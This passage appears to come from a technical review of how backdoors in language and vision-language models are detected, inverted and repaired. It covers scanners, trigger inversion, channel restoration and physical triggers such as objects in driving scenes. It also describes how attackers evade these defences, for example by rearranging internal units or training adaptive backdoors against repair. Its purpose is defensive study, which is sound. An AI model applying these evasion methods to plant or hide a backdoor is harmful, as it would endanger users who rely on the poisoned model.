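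A high rank doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. For harmful compliance, the researchers looked for words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA test, these words ranked just as high in a control model that was given the same prompts and always refused. The method therefore showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas a real defender would have to notice that "whale" was out of place.

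An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this method. Rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour, pushed the whale words from first place to 101st. When training changed only the matrices that read information, not those that write it, the words fell to 261st. Methods that compare the models' internal activity still found them in both cases. The backdoor was also present in 20% to 50% of the training examples. With a much smaller share, the strongest patterns in ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate task instead.

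### From evidence to a verdict

Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, combines several kinds of evidence to label a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It compares the weights with a clean reference if one is available, tries unusual tokens as possible triggers, measures internal activity, and checks the model's replies for requests to run programs or download files.

Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 model files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean files. A customer who rejected every suspicious file would have nothing left to install, and one who accepted them would let in one of the five backdoors. These figures may be optimistic, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on some of the same files.

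The four successes also provide little evidence about whether a backdoor can be found by reading weights. The scanner gives its strongest verdict only when a reply contains a dangerous request, so it has to run the model first. Unusual weights alone are not enough, which seems sensible given how much the poisoned and harmless LoRA updates resembled each other. A VLM that recommends acceleration when it sees a balloon would probably not receive the strongest verdict, since the scanner tries text tokens and looks for requests to use software.

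### Would this work when the trigger is an object?

No published test appears to have identified a backdoored VLM from its weights alone, whether the trigger was a pixel pattern or a real object. The two closest methods require running the model, although neither requires access to the trigger.

*EntropyScan* presents itself as the first detector to judge a whole VLM. It shows clean images to the suspect model and to the official one, and measures how each spreads its attention over the visual tokens in the first layer of the language model. It uses a variant of entropy:

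H = (1 − Σ pⱼ^q) / (q − 1)

Here pⱼ is the share of the visual attention on token j, and q controls how much the small shares count. With q set to 2, four tokens with equal shares give 0.75, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.06. The detector measures how far each image's value is from the official model's normal values. It classifies the suspect model as backdoored if the size of these deviations distinguishes it from the official model with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

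On LLaVA and Otter models with three kinds of attack, the detector as a whole had a reported AUROC of 0.966 and an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 98.5%. A check took 4.37 seconds on four graphics processors. The method assumes that harmless fine-tuning changes attention less than a backdoor does. This assumption may not hold for a customer whose images, such as medical scans, look nothing like the official model's training images.

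*HalluProbe* (2026) instead examines the words a VLM hallucinates, meaning words for things that aren't in the image. A backdoored model is more likely to hallucinate the attacker's planted words, so the detector measures how much more often the most common hallucinated word appears than the second most common. This method also tests the model's behaviour rather than its weights.

Without a direct test, we can only argue from the results for language models. Looking for the planted answer seems more promising than looking for the trigger, because a VLM's answer is text even when its trigger is an object. The whale words were still readable when the trigger was the subject of classical music rather than a fixed phrase. If an attacker used LoRA on the language model to link balloons with acceleration, "accelerate" might therefore stand out in ΔW, and the defender would know what the backdoor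 does but not what activates it. A backdoor that links a cone with "brake" would be harder to detect, since any driving model has to learn about braking. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a harmless model legitimately trained on the same subject as the backdoor.

Their approach looks much less promising if the provider tuned only the projector. All the matrices in the language model would then be unchanged, so neither their method nor Khilar's would have anything to read there. The defender could apply SVD to the projector's own weight difference, but its output enters the language model before the first layer. In the tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the weight-based translations were poor in the first eight layers, and a direction in the projector's output is even further from the final words. (Some repair methods use the projector's sensitivity to changes, which is a separate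 matter.)

Finding the trigger itself is harder still. Khilar could rank every possible token because the vocabulary is a finite list that includes the pieces of any text trigger. There is no such list for objects. A balloon produces different visual tokens at 2 metres and at 20, and none of them is in the vocabulary. The language model may represent a pictured balloon much as it does the word "balloon" in some of its layers, in which case the word might still rank highly, but that would need testing.

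A defender could try replacing the vocabulary with a catalogue of photographs. They would run each photograph through the base model's encoder and projector, measure how strongly ΔW acts on the resulting tokens, and compare this with clean fine-tuned models. This might expose a balloon trigger in a driving model, because clean driving models should react little to balloons. It would be less useful for a cone trigger, because all driving models react to cones, and it would miss an abstract sticker that wasn't in the catalogue. Searching for an unknown image that activates the backdoor requires running the suspect model, which the next section covers.

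Khilar cites cryptographic work showing that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection of them will find. This work extends to vision transformers, the type of network that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its image encoder. For attackers who can only poison the training data, however, Khilar cites an argument that any trigger a model can learn from that data can also be reconstructed from its weights. A customer who uploads poisoned examples is therefore easier to catch, at least in theory, than someone who publishes a tampered encoder.

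## Can the hidden trigger be reconstructed from the model?

Besides inspecting the weights, a defender who can run the suspect model can search for a change to the input that makes the model give one fixed output, whatever else is in the image. Researchers call this trigger inversion. A small change that works on every image is good evidence of a backdoor, and it may show what the trigger looks like.

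### Looking for the smallest trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced an inversion method for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut. To make a clean classifier label every photograph "stop sign", a defender would have to alter a large part of each picture, but if the model has learned that a small white square means "stop sign", altering an area the size of the square is enough.

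As in the earlier formula for a simple patch, a mask m sets where the candidate trigger goes and a pattern p sets its colours, and together they turn an image x into a triggered image x′. This time the defender knows neither m nor p. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, so the search can adjust it gradually. For a target class t, the search uses clean images x to find the m and p that minimise

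loss = error(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The error is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels it covers. The weight λ controls how much the mask's size counts, and the method adjusts λ so that adding the candidate trigger makes the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so they repeat the search for every class and compare the sizes of the masks. Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and the masks cover 92, 101, 88, 110, 97, 14, 104, 95, 90 and 99 pixels (these numbers are invented). The median is 96. The median distance from 96 is 5.5, which the method multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving about 8.2. The anomaly index of the sixth class is therefore

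(96 − 14) / 8.2 = 10

The method flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it would report a backdoor that targets the sixth class.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The triggers were squares or a watermark in the image file, covering about 1% to 7% of the picture. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 in a model with 1,283 classes. The full search of that model took 5.2 hours, but dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

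The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they didn't always look like the originals. One face-recognition model's trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, while the reconstructed mask had a size of 171. In another model, the original square covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. The search returns the most compact pattern that activates the backdoor, so a defender may learn that a backdoor exists without learning what the original trigger looks like.

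### When the answer is free text

A VLM has no short list of classes for the defender to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token answers, and in *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with answer length. Images are easier to search because pixel values can change gradually. The same kind of search could therefore still work on a VLM's images if the defender knew which answer to aim for.

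BAIT, a method for text-only language models, searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the planted answer, even without the trigger, when given an ordinary prompt and the answer's first token. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token, with a range of ordinary prompts. If the planted answer is "Visit our shop in Springfield today", starting with "The" should produce a different continuation for each prompt, but starting with "Visit" should produce the advertisement every time. Trying 50,000 first tokens is feasible, unlike trying every possible answer.

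According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods tested. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes some of the triggers: words, phrases, and pairs of sentences that activate the backdoor only when they appear together. In the tests with paired sentences, the planted answers were 5 to 20 words long.

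A defender could probably adapt BAIT to a VLM by using clean images as well as ordinary questions. The method would work the same way for a patch or a balloon, because it never has to describe the trigger. But a short recurring phrase such as "brake suddenly" is weak evidence of a backdoor, especially in a driving model with a few stock answers. Almost any model, backdoored or not, will continue "Once upon a" with "time". BAIT also seems a poor fit for backdoors that swap one concept for another or answer a hidden question, since these have no fixed sentence to find.

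*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) uses a different method to recover text triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the paper finds that a backdoored model will often output whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. A VLM that only writes text could hardly reproduce a poisoned photograph this way, although it might reproduce the planted answer.

### Ordinary words that look like triggers

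In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) restore the short list by treating a language model as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Ordinary words can still look like triggers. In one of their models, adding "Tell me seriously" to a negative review made the model call it positive. But when they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th.

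They therefore added a penalty for words that naturally belong with the target answer:

J = M + λ · C

M is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer, so it is low when a candidate trigger works well. C measures how closely the candidate's effect inside the model resembles the difference between a negative review and a genuinely positive one. The best candidates have the lowest J. With λ at 50, the scores are

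"Effective": 0.241 + 50 · 0.327 = 16.6

"seriously": 0.798 + 50 · 0.100 = 5.8

With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second.

Li and colleagues tested two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". On Qwen3-4B models that sorted questions into seven topics, the version of their method that searches through actual tokens identified 38 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Across the backdoored models, it recovered 55 of 60 tokens from the longer trigger, and it recovered "mb" every time. The search took about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A version that took 20 minutes could detect backdoors but not recover the trigger.

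An attacker can exploit the penalty. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", the method detected none of ten backdoored models, because these words are naturally associated with "positive". But the attack also became less precise, as 20 other positive words used in place of the trigger had a median success rate of 42%.

In a driving model, a similar penalty might rule out a cone as a trigger for "brake", because cones naturally cause braking, but it should keep a balloon that causes acceleration high on the list of suspected triggers. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work and call that case the most challenging version of the problem.

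### Finding the target in CLIP

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. CLIP can classify a photograph by picking the best match from any list of captions. In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues use this ability to find the attacker's target before they look for the trigger.

InverTune first computes a single change that, when added to any image, causes as many misclassifications as possible. It doesn't specify what the wrong labels should be. In a backdoored model, the easiest mistake to cause tends to be the one the attacker planted, so the method picks the label y with the largest increase in frequency:

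increase(y) = P_changed(y) − P_clean(y)

In a model whose backdoor targeted "mushroom", that label's share of the predictions rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

The search for a mask and pattern then works much as in Neural Cleanse, but with a four-part loss. The loss rewards a match between the altered image and the target caption, and penalises large changes to the image's features, visible changes to the picture, and a large mask. Finally, InverTune uses the reconstructed trigger to retrain the neurons that react to it.

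Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the training data and tested six attacks, all with triggers in the image file. These are the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Attack | Success with original trigger | Success with reconstructed trigger | Success with original trigger after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 87.7% | 83.7% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 90.2% | 0.14% |
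| SIG | 82.6% | 76.4% | 0.28% |
| WaNet | 96.2% | 90.8% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 75.6% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 89.7% | 0.49% |

The repair reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points for five of the attacks and raised it for BadEncoder. Sun and colleagues also designed a version of BadCLIP to resist inversion. Against this version, the reconstructed trigger worked only 63.5% of the time, but the repair still reduced attack success to 0.01%.

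These results are very good, and they include triggers that spread over the whole picture. However, Sun and colleagues say they are only trying to find a pattern that activates the same backdoor, not to copy the original trigger. For SIG and WaNet, the reconstructions were irregular patterns from which a defender would learn little about the trigger.

InverTune also depends on identifying the right target label. When it used "agaric" instead of "mushroom", BadCLIP's attack success rate after repair was still only 0.97%, but with the unrelated label "bee" it was 78.9%. The candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which Sun and colleagues consider broad enough for most purposes. That may be true for objects, but the list doesn't cover actions such as "brake suddenly". Repairing CLIP also doesn't remove a backdoor in a projector or language model attached to it later.

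### Sunglasses and smiles

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. If the trigger in the ten-class example needed a mask of 85 pixels instead of 14, its anomaly index would be (96 − 85) / 8.2, or about 1.3, and the model would pass as clean.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tried the method on a face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger. The reconstructed triggers had the wrong size, shape and colour. Even when Veldanda and Garg supplied the attacker's target class, retraining with the reconstructed trigger only reduced attack success from 99.98% to 38.09%. The method did better with a Post-it note on a traffic sign, reducing attack success from 99.82% to 12.39% without being given the target class. A Post-it note is a compact, solid patch, much like the triggers Wang and colleagues designed the method for. The paper doesn't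 describe the attacks in detail, so it isn't clear whether anyone wore real sunglasses.

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used triggers that change most of the face. In four of its eight models, the triggers were photo-app filters that made people look older or younger, or added makeup or a smile. These filters altered 78% to 88% of the image. The other four models had physical triggers, which were natural expressions in real photographs: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth.

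Neural Cleanse identified the right target only when the trigger was arched eyebrows. Each of the eight models distinguished ten people, so guessing at random would have about a 57% chance of finding the right target for at least one model. One success is therefore no evidence that the method works on such triggers. The patterns it reconstructed looked like random noise, and the one for arched eyebrows activated the backdoor in only one of ten test images.

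The filters were a particularly hard test because each backdoor worked on photographs of only one person, and Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on everyone. That doesn't explain its failure on the natural expressions, which worked on all ten people. For narrowed eyes, the pattern reconstructed for the correct target worked on half the test images, but the outlier test identified the wrong person as the target.

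### Why a mask describes an object badly

A mask and pattern specify one set of pixels in one place. The balloon from the earlier example would need a mask covering about six times as many pixels at 2 metres as at 5 metres. A smile is harder to specify because it moves different pixels on every face. No single mask can describe it, and pasting one person's smile onto other faces would not reproduce the expression.

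A defender doesn't need a full description of the balloon, since one view of it that works on every image would be enough to reveal the backdoor. The search might find such a view, or a patch of noise that has the same effect on the model. Noise could be useful for repair, as it was with InverTune, but the operator of a car couldn't learn from it that the trigger is a balloon.

Meaningful objects also make the outlier test less reliable. Pasting a small picture of a pedestrian onto an empty road should make any good driving model brake, so the smallest mask for "brake" may be small whether or not the model has a backdoor.

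### Searching through features and generated images

Newer methods try to avoid assumptions about what the trigger looks like. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) searches for a change to a classifier's internal features instead of to the image's pixels. This seems better suited to a physical trigger such as a balloon, since a model that recognises balloons at several distances presumably represents them similarly. But a defender who finds the change still has to work out which object causes it.

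*DISTIL* (2025) produces candidate triggers with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by the suspect classifier. It reports improvements over other methods of up to 7.1% in accuracy on BackdoorBench, a standard set of backdoor tests, and 9.4% in scanning object detectors, which locate things in a picture. Neither figure measures how well the method would recover a real object that triggers a VLM's backdoor.

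Still, an image generator could in principle draw a whole balloon, at different sizes and in different light, where a pixel search might return noise. For a driving VLM, a defender could use a BAIT-style search to find a suspicious answer, such as "accelerate", and then generate street scenes that make this answer more likely. Many of these scenes would probably show green lights and empty roads. To filter them out, the defender could run a clean driving model on the same scenes and keep only those where the two models disagree. If most of the remaining scenes contained a balloon, a person could easily recognise it as the trigger.

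## Can a backdoored model be repaired without knowing the trigger?

A defender who can't reconstruct the trigger may still be able to break the backdoor by changing the model's weights. A repair is done once, whereas run-time screening slows every answer. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this slowdown for two run-time methods on LLaVA-1.5. CleanSight added 50% to the time per answer, and PurMM more than tripled it.

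The simplest repair is to fine-tune the suspect model again on clean examples. Newer methods compare the suspect model's weights with the published weights from before fine-tuning, and undo part of the change.

### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor in place

Suppose that a driving model computes its score for "brake" from two features of the image:

score = a · h + b · t

Here h measures real hazards, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's training has made b large. Each step of further fine-tuning changes b by an amount proportional to

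error · t

In every clean image t is 0, so b never changes. Nothing in the clean data contradicts the rule "brake when the trigger appears".

Real networks don't separate features this neatly, so clean training also changes weights that the backdoor uses, which can weaken it. Bigger changes are more likely to break the backdoor, but they also do more damage to the model's normal performance. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used 500 clean images to fine-tune a small image classifier whose backdoor was triggered by a picture blended into the input. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. At a rate of 0.01, attack success fell from 100% to 47.2% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 92.1%. At 0.02, they fell to 10.2% and 89.0%.

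The results for VLMs are much less consistent. Yang and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, both took backdoored LLaVA-1.5 projectors and trained them further on clean data, going through the data twice. These are the attack success rates for COCO captions:

| Attack and trigger | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
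|---|---|---|
| BadNet, small patch | 99.4% → 99.4% | 99.4% → 98.4% |
| TrojVLM, small patch | 93.5% → 93.5% | 100% → 96.1% |
| VLOOD, small patch | 98.7% → 98.7% | 81.6% → 28.3% |
| Blended, picture over the whole image | 95.4% → 0% | 97.9% → 93.2% |
| ISSBA, faint pattern that differs for each image | 97.2% → 1.8% | 98.4% → 83.6% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 92.4% → 0% | 98.6% → 96.3% |

The two columns conflict on which triggers clean fine-tuning removes. The first suggests that it removes triggers that cover the whole image but not patches, while the second contradicts this. Differences in the training settings probably explain the conflict, but it isn't clear which ones matter. A real defender couldn't tell which column applied to their model, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

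Clean fine-tuning can also ruin the model. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL, it reduced the WaNet attack's success rate to 0% but also reduced accuracy on VQAv2 from 80.4% to 0.2%.

### A trigger that consists of a mismatch

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* presents BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a conflict between the image and the question. In one example, the image shows a cat in a green tie. The backdoored model outputs "green" when the question is about the cat's tie, but "Bomb" when it is about the dog's tie. Some versions of the attack create the conflict by changing the question, and others by using software to recolour or replace an object in the image.

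The researchers planted the backdoor with 250 poisoned examples alongside 5,000 clean ones, then tried two defences. One was LoRA fine-tuning on 500 clean examples. The other was a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before each conversation. It told the model to be honest, and to explain the problem if a question made no sense or was factually incoherent. The prompt didn't mention backdoors, but its description of such questions fits the trigger fairly well.

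These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs:

| Mismatch | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | With system prompt | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed in the question | 66.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Colour changed in the image | 67.8% | 93.1% | 93.4% | 85.0% |
| Object changed in the question | 67.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
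| Object changed in the image | 66.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 81.0% |

(The paper's defence table seems to have its labels swapped, so these rows are matched to the undefended success rates in its main results.)

The backdoor barely affected ordinary accuracy, which was 67.7% in a model fine-tuned only on clean data. Across four models and two datasets, clean fine-tuning never lowered attack success by more than about 10 percentage points. The system prompt lowered it in only one of 32 tests, by a quarter of a percentage point. The paper doesn't report accuracy after either defence.

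The scoring makes both defences look a little worse than they are. The researchers tried several mismatches for many of the image-question pairs and counted a success if any of them worked. If each of three mismatches worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the reported rate would be

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

Fine-tuning may therefore have weakened individual triggers more than the table suggests, though hardly enough to make the model safe.

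A backdoor triggered by an everyday object might be easier to repair. A clean driving dataset probably contains traffic cones with the answer "slow down", so t would be 1 in some clean examples and training would work against the planted rule. The dataset is much less likely to contain a child with a red balloon. The next section covers Ni and colleagues' test of clean fine-tuning against object triggers. The section after that covers INFUSE, a backdoor in robot models that survives clean fine-tuning.

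### Perturb, select, restore

Liu and colleagues' own method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), is based on a difference they found between clean and backdoored projectors. They multiplied each weight in a projector by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and searched for the factors that most increased the model's error on a clean example. The sensitivity of the projector is the size of this increase:

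ΔL = L_perturbed − L_original

Liu and colleagues compared one LLaVA-1.5 projector fine-tuned on clean data with three backdoored ones, using 64 clean examples each from COCO and VQAv2. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.10, the error grew more in each of the backdoored projectors than in the clean one. They call this projection fragility.

Wu and Wang had earlier found the same thing in image classifiers. Their explanation is that the neurons responsible for the backdoor are nearly inactive on clean images, but small changes to the weights can activate them. The classifier then tends to choose the attacker's class even without the trigger.

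PSR uses this sensitivity to decide which parts of the projector to repair. Each layer of the projector outputs a list of numbers, called channels, and computes each channel from its own row of weights plus a constant, the bias. The method works as follows:

1. Give every channel i a robustness score θᵢ, starting at 1, and multiply the channel's output by θᵢ · (1 + δᵢ). The perturbation δᵢ must stay between −0.016 and 0.016.
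2. Find perturbations that increase the model's error on clean examples.
3. Adjust the scores, within the range from 0 to 1, to reduce the objective J below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 rounds, using a set of 256 clean examples. The model's weights don't change during this search.
5. In each layer, select the channels with the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues recommend selecting 30%.
6. Replace the weights and biases of those channels with their pretrained values, and discard the scores and perturbations.

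The objective in step 3 is

J = L(θ, δ) + 0.5 · L(θ, 0) + 0.006 · Σθᵢ

The first term is the error with the perturbations. Turning down a fragile channel reduces this error, so fragile channels get low scores. The second term is the error without perturbations, which protects channels necessary for ordinary answers. The third term lowers all the scores slightly.

Suppose that a layer has four channels and two inputs, with no biases (all the numbers are invented). Selecting 30% of four channels gives 1.2, which PSR rounds up to two:

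| Channel | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuned weights | Score | Weights after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.93 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 2.4) | 0.21 | (0.1, 0.4) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.58 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.88 | (0.2, 0.8) |

In an example where a clean image produces the inputs (1, 0.1) and a triggered one produces (1, 1), the attacker has made channel 2 react strongly to the trigger. PSR reduces channel 2's output on the triggered image from 2.5 to 0.5. But it also undoes the fine-tuning of channel 3, which had learned only something useful, so that channel's output on the clean image falls from 0.53 to 0.33, its value before fine-tuning.

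### How well PSR works

Liu and colleagues tested PSR on LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, with COCO captions and VQAv2 questions. They used the same six attacks as in the earlier table. Across all 24 combinations, attack success after the repair was at most 1.7%. These are the results for Qwen3-VL on COCO, along with those for restoring the same number of channels at random:

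| Attack | No defence | Random channels | PSR | Clean caption score with PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.3% | 53.5% | 0.9% | 128.4 → 124.4 |
| TrojVLM | 97.4% | 67.8% | 0.3% | 126.1 → 125.4 |
| VLOOD | 91.5% | 22.4% | 0% | 127.7 → 127.3 |
| Blended | 91.7% | 16.4% | 1.7% | 127.7 → 123.0 |
| ISSBA | 91.3% | 38.3% | 0% | 128.1 → 126.0 |
| WaNet | 95.6% | 47.6% | 0.04% | 121.7 → 126.1 |

The scores clearly matter here, but they matter less for LLaVA-1.5, whose projector is simpler. On COCO, restoring random channels reduced BadNet's success rate to 0.7%, compared with 0.8% for PSR. Much of the benefit may therefore come from undoing a large part of the fine-tuning, regardless of which part.

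PSR changed accuracy on VQAv2 by no more than 2 points for five of the attacks. The exception was VLOOD, which had already damaged both models. The repair reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 41.6% to 26.6% but raised Qwen3-VL's from 49.0% to 53.7%.

The tests also included adaptive attackers, the strongest of whom simulated the whole repair while training the backdoor. Across three strategies and four triggers on Qwen3-VL, these attacks succeeded 78.6% to 99.9% of the time before the repair and at most 2.9% of the time afterwards. As with CleanSight, the same team designed the attacks and the defence. Some of its members also worked on CleanSight.

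None of the six triggers was an object. A cone could be a difficult trigger because a driving model may use the same channels for the planted rule and for its legitimate response to cones. Restoring those channels to remove the rule would then also remove the legitimate response.

### What restoration costs

PSR needs a pretrained projector that the defender trusts, so it can't remove a backdoor already in the downloaded projector. Liu and colleagues also tested only backdoors in the projector, not in the image encoder or language model.

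Restoring more channels removes more of what the model has learned. When Liu and colleagues restored every channel in Qwen3-VL, attack success fell to 0%, but the caption score also fell, to 68.8. Part of that drop is probably due to style, since Yang and colleagues point out that Qwen3-VL normally writes longer captions than the scoring favours. A model fine-tuned on medical scans could lose actual knowledge.

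A defender with a trusted projector and clean examples could instead discard the suspect projector and fine-tune the trusted one. The result can't contain the attacker's backdoor if the rest of the model is clean. Neither paper tests this baseline. The comparison would be useful because PSR is only worthwhile if the suspect model has learned something that the trusted one couldn't learn from the defender's few hundred examples.

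Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, tries to remove less of the fine-tuning. It briefly trains a copy of the pretrained projector on 64 clean examples to see in which directions clean training changes the weights. It then uses SVD to find the strongest input directions in the suspect model's weight difference, and removes those more than 50 degrees away from the clean ones:

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

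The columns of D are the directions to remove. The reported attack success was 0% in all 24 combinations of the same two models, the same tasks and versions of the same six attacks. In a separate test with a backdoor in the image encoder alone, attack success fell from 96.9% to 6.8%. Again, none of the triggers in the main tests was an object.

An adaptive attacker can defeat OrthoPurify's default setting by keeping the backdoor close to the clean directions. Attack success was still 91% to 96% after this kind of backdoor was repaired. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced attack success to 0% with little effect on captions, but the defender has to choose this stricter setting without knowing whether anyone has tried to evade the default.

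### Could sensitivity reveal a backdoor?

If backdoored projectors are more fragile than clean ones, a defender might be able to use fragility to decide whether a model needs repairing. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and their comparison included only one clean projector. A detector would need a threshold that holds for clean projectors trained on many tasks, since a clean projector fine-tuned heavily on unusual images might also be fragile.

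PSR's selection step can't be used to tell whether a model is backdoored, because it always selects a fixed share of the channels, even in a clean model. OrthoPurify can't be used this way either, because it found directions to remove in all four clean models that Yang and colleagues checked. Removing them lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score from 71.0 to 66.9.

*BAN* (2024) provides a precedent in image classifiers. Xu, Liu and colleagues perturbed a classifier's weights to increase its error on clean images and checked whether the mistakes concentrated on one class. The results varied a lot between repeated searches, so they added a step that separates ordinary features from those the backdoor uses. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) describes a similar attempt on image generators, in which raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 spoiled the result.

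The equivalent test for a VLM would be to perturb the projector and check whether unrelated clean images start to produce the same sentence. That would be a more specific sign of a backdoor than a rise in error, although in a driving model "brake" would again be harder to interpret than "accelerate".

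## How have defences fared against physical triggers in image classifiers and vision-language models?

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far, including PSR and OrthoPurify, only on trigger patterns in image files. The most detailed evidence about physical triggers comes from face-recognition models, a kind of image classifier, and the defences tested on them did badly. There is less evidence for VLMs, partly because the usual tests leave out physical triggers.

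### What the usual tests cover

*BackdoorVLM* runs twelve attacks, so it gives a fair idea of what researchers normally test. This is how the twelve fit the four levels of realism:

| Attacks | Trigger at test time | Level of realism |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets-T, BadNets-MT, AddSent | Words or a sentence in the question | No image trigger |
| BadNets-I, Blended, SIG, ImgTrojan | A patch, a blended picture, a wave pattern or a replacement for the whole image | Pixel trigger |
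| BadNets-MM, Dual-Key, VL-Trojan, MABA | Words plus a patch or a blended pattern | Pixel trigger |
| Shadowcast | Nothing added | Ordinary photograph |

None of the attacks uses an edited-in object, a photograph of a planted object or a live test. Shadowcast comes closest. The attacker alters training images so that the model confuses two concepts, here cars and bananas, which effectively makes any ordinary photograph of a car the trigger. Its success rate in the benchmark was 0% on both models, probably because it was designed for concepts that resemble each other. The benchmark lists Ni and colleagues' driving attack among existing methods but doesn't run it, and its paper acknowledges that the benchmark offers little support for research on defences.

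The four attacks that combine words with an image trigger are also weaker evidence about image triggers than the table suggests. When BadNets-MM planted a refusal in LLaVA-1.5, the full trigger and the words alone each worked 100% of the time, while the patch alone never worked. Across all four attacks, both models and every goal, the image trigger alone succeeded at most 11.2% of the time. A defence that stopped one of these attacks might have worked only against the words.

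*Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, surveys 16 papers on backdoors in models that combine images and text. Fourteen used custom datasets that don't overlap, and only two reused an existing dataset unchanged. Fewer than 20%, so at most three, tested robustness outside their main attack setting. The preprint's list of triggers includes visual patches, key phrases, instructions and semantic concepts, but no physical objects. Of these, only visual patches clearly belong to one of the four levels of realism, the lowest. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the benchmark's.

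### Seven objects and ten faces

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven trigger objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, white tape, a bandana, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos, one outlined and one filled in. The researchers took 3,205 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 showed a trigger. They then fine-tuned models to recognise the ten people, but labelled the triggered training photographs as one chosen person.

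With 25% of the training images poisoned, six of the seven objects made VGG16, a widely used network, identify the wearer as the chosen person 98% to 100% of the time. The model still recognised people without the trigger at least 98% of the time. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, because face-recognition models rely little on anything beside the face. When the researchers moved the earrings to the middle of the face with software, the success rate rose to 99%. They left earrings out of the defence tests.

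The attack also succeeded 95% of the time in video stills of volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting. To imitate a poor camera, the researchers blurred the test photographs, compressed them and added noise. The sunglasses and bandana triggers still worked when the image was bad enough to reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. A defender who degraded images to disable these triggers could therefore reduce the model's ordinary accuracy before the triggers stopped working.

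### Four defences, six objects

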